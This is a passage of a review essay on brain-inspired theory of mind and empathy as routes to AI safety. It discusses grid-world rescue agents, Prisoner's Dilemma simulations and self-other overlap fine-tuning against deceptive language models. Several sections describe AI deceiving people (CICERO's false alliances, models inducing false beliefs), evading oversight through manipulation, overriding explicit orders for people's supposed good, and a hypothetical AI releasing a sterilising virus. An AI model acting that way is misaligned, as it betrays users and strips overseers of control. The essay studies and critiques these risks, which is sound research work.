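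The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how heavily side effects and effects on others count in the agent's decisions. Suppose both are 10, and smashing a vat has a side-effect penalty of 0.2. If this frees someone and the empathy term is 0.5, the total is (−0.01 − 2 + 5)/10, or about 0.3, so the act is worth doing. If the vat is empty, the empathy term is zero and the total is about −0.2, so it is not.

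An advantage of random rewards over asking "what would I do there?" is that the agent doesn't have to assume the other shares its goal. But it still assumes that whatever limits its own options is bad for the other, so it would also "rescue" a child hiding in a dry vat during hide-and-seek. Its theory of mind is also fairly limited, since it sees the whole grid and never has to work out what the other believes.

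### What each part of the reward does

Tong and colleagues trained the agent with different parts of the reward switched on. The table shows the share of vats left intact in tasks where nobody is trapped, and the share of people rescued in the other tasks.

| Task and measure | Ordinary reward only | With side-effect term | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats intact | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
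| Person in a vat in the way: rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Person in a vat to the side: rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| C-shaped layout, empty vats: vats intact | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |

The second row shows why it is risky to infer motives from behaviour. An agent with no empathy term rescued the trapped person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. When the person was off to the side, it never helped. Adding the empathy term raised the rescue rate in that case from zero to 99.8%, which is the paper's best evidence that the term works.

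The second row also shows that a safety measure can do harm when used alone. With only the side-effect term added, rescues fell from 98.7% to 0.3%, because the agent had learned to leave vats alone and had no incentive to make an exception for a rescue.

The method did less well on the C-shaped task, where on average a third of the vats still ended up broken although nobody was in them. Tong and colleagues nevertheless say it avoided side effects in all six test layouts. The path they illustrate for this one is a clean detour, so the average must include many episodes that went differently.

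In the most complicated layout, the agent should smash one vat to free a person and take a detour to avoid breaking another vat. With both the empathy and side-effect terms, it rescued the person 99.7% of the time and left 51.9% of the vats intact, compared with 56.1% with the empathy term alone. So the side-effect term doesn't seem to spare vats during a rescue. Tong and colleagues suggest that keeping vats intact may also be in the other agent's interest, which would mean the empathy term already covers it.

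The method worked with both ordinary and spiking networks, which the researchers expected because nothing in it depends on the type of network. They acknowledge that their environment is still too simple and that the agent does not understand human morality. The reward formula also limits what "autonomous" can mean in the paper's title, because the designers chose to include the empathy term and set its weight. The term is still more general than a bonus for each rescue, since it does not refer to vats.

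### An agent that shares distress

While the agent in the vat experiment calculates that another is badly off, the agent built by Feifei Zhao and colleagues has a simple form of affective empathy. When this agent is in danger, neurons representing negative emotion fire and the agent changes from green to red, and STDP links the two. When it later sees another agent turn red, its own emotion neurons fire and suppress neurons representing dopamine. Helping the other agent restores the dopamine signal, which acts as a reward. With the emotion neurons at 95% of their full firing rate, the agent learned to help in every episode, even when this delayed its own task. At 20% or below, it never helped.

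Three such agents also played a game with ten snowdrifts, where everyone gains when one is cleared but whoever clears it loses some reward. They cleared about 8.5 on average, compared with 4.28 for a standard learning method and 6.71 for agents trained to maximise their average reward. Empathy may not explain the whole gap, since these agents cleared only 0.29 with empathy switched off, far fewer than the standard method.

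An agent that shares another's distress is easy to exploit. When the other agent faked distress half the time, the empathic agent was fooled 63 times in ten trials and reached its own goal in only four of them. Feifei Zhao and colleagues fixed this by adding cognitive empathy, so that the agent also checked whether the other's surroundings gave it any reason to be distressed. It then ignored all the faked distress and reached its goal in all ten trials. The researchers admit that the deception was crude and that a cleverer one would be harder to counter.

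## Do theory of mind and empathy make AI safer?

On safety, Zhao claims only that theory-of-mind models reduce risks to other agents and might later help AI develop moral intuition. When Zhao and colleagues sum up the impact of ToCM, they mention performance, efficiency and quick adaptation, but not safety.

Zeng, Feifei Zhao and colleagues make a much larger claim in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), which Zhuoya Zhao did not co-write. They discuss how to keep an AI far more intelligent than people in line with human interests, and they regard self-awareness, theory of mind and affective empathy as essential to the emergence of morality. They also write that training language models on human feedback, a standard way to shape their behavior, "cannot help to achieve real moral AI".

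They object to human feedback partly on practical grounds, because people can't give useful feedback on work they are unable to judge. Their philosophical objection borrows from the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming. They argue that training on human data puts both good and evil into a model, and feedback is supposed to teach it to know one from the other. But in their view, knowing requires understanding, which requires thinking, and the group had already argued in 2024 that thinking requires a self. Even if this is right, it shows only that such a model isn't moral. The model could still be safe, just as a lift with working brakes is safe without understanding good and evil.

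Getting from Zhao's grid worlds to a safe superintelligence takes four claims, though neither Zhao nor Zeng sets them out as a list:

1. Much of the harm AI might do comes from failing to represent what others believe or will suffer.
2. Theory of mind supplies that representation.
3. An agent that has theory of mind will use it to help.
4. It will go on helping when it is far more capable than people.

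### Which harms come from not understanding others?

The group's standard example of harm from ignorance is a pedestrian who walks into someone hidden behind a wall. In the *BrainCog* (2022) version of the rescue experiment, an agent watches others move around two layouts and then has to predict a danger in a third. It steps in only with theory of mind. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the prediction triggers the rescue and an agent without theory of mind doesn't make one.

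A better argument is that an AI with a good theory of mind should make fewer disastrous mistakes about what its instructions mean. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* describes a basic problem in AI safety as getting systems to do what people mean, not just what they say. People manage this partly by working out what a speaker intends.

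But plenty of harm has other causes. The same article shows an image classifier that labels a photograph of a chihuahua correctly, then labels it a microwave with high confidence after someone adds a little invisible noise. Understanding other minds won't fix that. Other harm comes from systems that model people fairly well. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's CICERO, which formed false alliances with human players in the strategy game Diplomacy. So the claim about ignorance is true of many accidents and misunderstandings, but it leaves out deliberate harm, the kind Zeng and colleagues fear most from a superintelligence.

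### Can machines represent what others believe and suffer?

Language models offer a much harder test than a grid, because they are not given a map of who can see what. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several of them with people on tests of cognitive empathy, and reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human participants at recognising misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion in stories.

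High scores on story tests may not mean much, though. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews dozens of studies and finds that most of their authors are sceptical. Some models failed when researchers made trivial changes to familiar tasks, and one recent paper suggests that models may be able to solve the benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental state. A test of 22 models, including GPT-5.1, found persistent weaknesses in particular abilities. Newer models may do better, but higher scores wouldn't show whether the tests measure the right thing.

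SimpleToM, a benchmark in Cuzzolin's review, separates two abilities that matter for safety, inferring what someone knows and predicting what they will do. In one of its stories, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The model must also judge whether her behaviour makes sense. A model that infers Mary is unaware of the mould but can't predict that she will pay for the can would not recognise that she needs a warning. Zhao's ToM-SNN explicitly predicts actions from beliefs, which is a point in favour of its design.

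Suffering is harder to represent than belief. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, offer a definition that a machine could in principle compute. They work in active inference, a theory in which an agent's model of the world also contains its preferences, so that it "expects" what it wants. Harm is then a measure of how badly events fit the model:

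$$\text{harm}(t) = -\log P(d)$$

Here $d$ is what the person has experienced up to time $t$, and $P(d)$ is the probability of $d$ under their model. An experience with probability 0.9 counts as about 0.1 units of harm, and one with probability 0.01 counts as 4.6. An AI that had learned someone's model could use it to estimate how much an event would hurt them.

It is difficult to distinguish what people want from what they have learned to expect. A prisoner who is beaten every morning is not surprised by the beating, so a careless version of the formula would record very little harm. Da Costa and colleagues say that agents able to learn other agents' models in this way still have to be developed.

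### Why prediction does not produce help

Even if an AI understands what others believe and want, the safety argument also depends on the AI using that knowledge kindly. The evidence goes against the simple version of the argument, in which understanding others leads to kindness.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the two things directly. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and then weighs its own payoff against its partner's. Written as a value to maximise, the rule is:

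$$V(a) = (1-\lambda)\,V_{self}(a) + \lambda\,V_{other}(a)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the agent cares, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism.

A little algebra shows why prediction alone can't help. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner cooperates. On average, cooperating earns the agent $3q$ and defecting earns it $1+4q$. The partner gets $5-2q$ if the agent cooperates and $1-q$ if it defects. For an agent that looks only one move ahead, and ignoring any value it places on learning about its partner, cooperation is better than defection by

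$$5\lambda - (1+q)$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, this is negative for every $q$, so the agent defects no matter how well it predicts its partner's choice. When $\lambda$ is 0.6, it is positive for every $q$, so the agent cooperates even if it is certain that its partner won't.

The simulations are consistent with this. Pairs of agents with no concern for each other almost never cooperated, whether or not they learned to predict their partners. Pairs with $\lambda$ at 0.6 used the same prediction method and settled into lasting cooperation. But when a caring agent met a self-interested one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and finished 4.99 points behind per round, almost the largest gap the game allows.

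The Prisoner's Dilemma is a hard test because defecting always brings a higher reward in any single round. Many everyday situations involve less conflict. Two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, and each is safer if they can predict what the other will do. Interests also align in Zhao's cooperative tasks, where the team shares its reward. Theory of mind alone can make agents safer in such cases, but when interests conflict, the designers have to add concern for others separately, as they did with ToM-SNN's fixed helping policy and the empathy term in the vat experiment.

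### The same skill serves deception

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could use a strong theory of mind to escape oversight through deception, concealment and manipulation. They cite a 2024 study by Thilo Hagendorff which found that language models can already induce false beliefs in other agents. Zhao's MAToM was an earlier, harmless example of theory of mind helping an agent against others, since it earned more reward in competition as well as cooperation.

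Da Costa and colleagues also say that empathy alone, by which they mean having beliefs about another's mental state, "does not guarantee benevolence or safety". They add that goodwill doesn't guarantee honesty. An AI that wanted to make people better off might decide that lying to them would help.

Theory of mind can also help people catch deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures of how deceptive a conversation is. The measure that tracked the listener's false beliefs matched human ratings best, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements. This makes sense, because a speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make models less deceptive. Here, people use a representation of the listener's beliefs to check the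 model from outside, so they don't have to assume it has good motives.

### Would shared feeling supply the motive?

Zeng's group wants to fill the gap with affective empathy. *Super Co-alignment* cites a 2023 article by Christov-Moore and colleagues, *Preventing Antisocial Robots*, in support of building social capacities into AI as it develops. It also draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's evolutionary argument that morality began with mammals caring for their young, reinforced by distress at separation and pleasure in company, and that this care later extended to mates, kin and larger groups. Zeng and colleagues want machines to develop morality through what they call "self-other resonance", in which an agent feels another's situation as its own.

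Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) independently reached similar conclusions in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*. They say that all machines are psychopaths by default. They imagine an AI that calculates a 60% chance of human extinction from population growth and releases a virus that sterilises half the people who catch it. They argue that most people find this abhorrent because they think about how it would affect themselves, their loved ones and society, probably in that order.

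That order is also the main objection to relying on empathy. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, supports building affective empathy into AI but warns that in people it can bias them and lead them to favour their own group. Someone who feels another's pain too strongly may also look for a way to stop feeling it instead of helping. Psychologists disagree about how much morality depends on empathy. Wyrick cites Jean Decety and Jason Cowell's 2014 work for the view that empathy motivates care, but their work also supports the argument that empathy is partial and that morality may not require it. Partiality could be a serious fault in an AI, because an AI that cared most about whatever resembles it would care less about people.

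Concern for others also seems possible without shared feeling. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, giving weight to the partner's payoff through $\lambda$ was enough to produce cooperation, without any sharing of emotion. Da Costa and colleagues point out that human gut bacteria are broadly aligned with their host without any theory of mind. Bacteria are a weak model for a superintelligence, but the example shows that compatible interests can come from the structure of a system.

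The group replies that inner motives and outside oversight are both necessary. Empathy is supposed to give an AI a reason to avoid harm in situations that no rule covers, while overseers set firm limits and decide the hard cases. Zeng and colleagues accept that an AI's own standards of justice will often differ from what people want in moral dilemmas. This position is sensible, but it is much weaker than the claim that empathy makes AI safe.

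### Training a language model to treat others like itself

Carauleanu and colleagues have come closest to testing self-other resonance in language models. They start from findings that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own experiences and to those of others, and that people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. Their method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, makes a model's internal activity when it reasons about itself more similar to its activity when it reasons about someone else.

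In the test scenario, the model plays a character who wants to steal an expensive object and knows which room it is in. Bob, a burglar, wants the same object and asks which room to go to. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model recommends a room to itself or to Bob. They trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between its activations on the two prompts at one chosen layer. Nobody would send themselves to the wrong room, so a model that handles Bob's case more like its own should stop misdirecting him.

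| Model | Deceptive answers before | Asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The drop in deception is large, whereas asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. General ability fell slightly in the two bigger models. The main weakness is that the effect doesn't generalize reliably. In a treasure hunt with a similar choice, the two bigger models stopped deceiving, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases. The scenarios are also all very similar, and the "honest" answer in the main one helps a burglar find the valuables. The models may have learned the much narrower habit of naming the room with the valuable object in it, rather than honesty.

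Overlap training is in tension with theory of mind, which the group doesn't address when it discusses resonance. Brain-ToM passed its false-belief tests by keeping self and other apart and suppressing its own point of view, whereas overlap training makes a model's representations of self and other more alike. A model with complete overlap couldn't deceive Bob, but it would also fail the Sally-Anne test. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this by asking where Bob thinks an object is when he and the model have seen it in different places. Two models still answered perfectly, while the largest fell from 100% to 95.2%. A modest amount of overlap seems compatible with knowing who believes what, but nobody has shown how much would make a model lose that ability.

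Measuring whether a model has affective empathy is even harder. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, the models that did well on cognitive tests scored far below people on a standard questionnaire about feelings. But the questionnaire relies on self-report, so the score depends on how a model has learned to talk about itself. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) criticises existing automatic ratings of models' replies for relying on superficial signs of warmth and for a bias related to reply length. It presents a new set of evaluators trained on about 45,000 varied texts. Even a perfect score for empathetic writing would not show how the model acts when kindness puts it at a disadvantage.

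### When the agent is more capable than people

Zeng and colleagues want to give AI a sense of self and empathy now, while people can still control it, as one would teach a child. They hope that if AI learns these early, it will still care about weaker beings when it becomes superintelligent.

The results for self-other overlap are mildly encouraging, since the largest model ended up the least deceptive. But the three models came from different families, and all are far weaker than current systems. Wyrick found that small networks in a simple game about two animals, Frog and Toad, can develop units that respond both to their own distress and to another's. Wyrick's explanation is that a network of limited size has to reuse the same patterns for self and other, while one with spare capacity can memorise each situation separately. If that is right, empathy is unlikely to arise unprompted just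 because a model gets bigger.

Another worry is that some of a far-sighted agent's good behaviour may depend on the other side's ability to retaliate, which people might not have against a superintelligence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, at a fairly low level of concern ($\lambda$ of 0.3), an agent that looked one move ahead cooperated 47% of the time with a partner that copied the agent's last move. When it looked two moves ahead, it cooperated 95% of the time, because it could see that defection would bring retaliation. Looking further ahead made little difference against partners that didn't respond to its actions.

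Da Costa and colleagues observe that an agent designed to protect people's well-being would do what it judged best for them, even against their explicit orders. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough.

*Super Co-alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of humanity under a superintelligence to gorillas under humanity, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Zeng and colleagues answer that gorillas had no way to shape human beings, while people can shape AI. That difference is real, but gorillas are endangered even though humans have self-awareness, theory of mind and affective empathy, the capacities that the group wants to build.

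Human oversight doesn't solve the problem either. The group relies on human guidance to settle moral dilemmas, but it also expects direct human supervision to fail once AI is much more intelligent than its supervisors. Safety would then depend on whether the AI keeps what it learned early on. Zeng and colleagues say there would be "no guarantee" of harmony, and they expect a superintelligence to revise human values and ask for rights of its own. Their proposal gives a reason to hope for a good outcome, but they don't claim to have shown that empathy would survive such a change.

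### Does it help to be like a brain?

These results do not depend on spikes, and both ToCM and the vat experiment also worked with ordinary networks. Albarracin and colleagues expect that any system will behave as theirs did if it separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes. Spiking networks may save energy, but there is no evidence that they make an agent more considerate or harder to corrupt.

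Self-other overlap is an idea from neuroscience that Carauleanu and colleagues applied to ordinary language models in about an hour on one graphics processor. The Transmitter's article recommends this kind of selective borrowing. It warns that not everything about humans is safe, and that researchers still know little about how people simulate other minds to cooperate. Cuzzolin likewise concludes that neuroscience can't yet give strong guidance on how to design a machine theory of mind. A module named after the temporo-parietal junction is therefore a hypothesis about what that region does, and its name is no evidence that it is safe.

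### How others have used Zhao's work

Other researchers mostly cite Zhao's papers as examples of brain-inspired theory of mind, and seldom for their claims about safety. The survey *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024) lists the MAToM paper among its references. Cuzzolin cites the paper as an example of a biologically inspired spiking model, but doesn't examine its results. MAToM fits rather well with two of Cuzzolin's recommendations, that an observer should begin by simulating others with its own reasoning and should then learn from watching and interacting with them.

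The most detailed outside discussion of Zhao's models is *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning*, by Ashena Gorgan Mohammadi and Mohammad Ganjtabesh of the University of Tehran. It describes ToM-SNN module by module and calls it biologically plausible, but objects that neither it nor Brain-ToM explicitly includes imitation or the mirror neuron system, which Zhao and colleagues had also named as a next step. Gorgan Mohammadi and Ganjtabesh's own spiking network learned the Atari game River Raid by watching an expert play, and did significantly better than identical networks that learned only from reward.

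Nobody seems to have published a critique of Zhao's safety claims or independently tried to repeat the rescue experiment. The objections from Da Costa, Albarracin, Wyrick and their colleagues concern empathy and theory of mind in AI generally. They count against the broad hopes in *Super Co-alignment* much more than against Zhao's narrower finding that an agent can use another agent's false belief to predict a collision.
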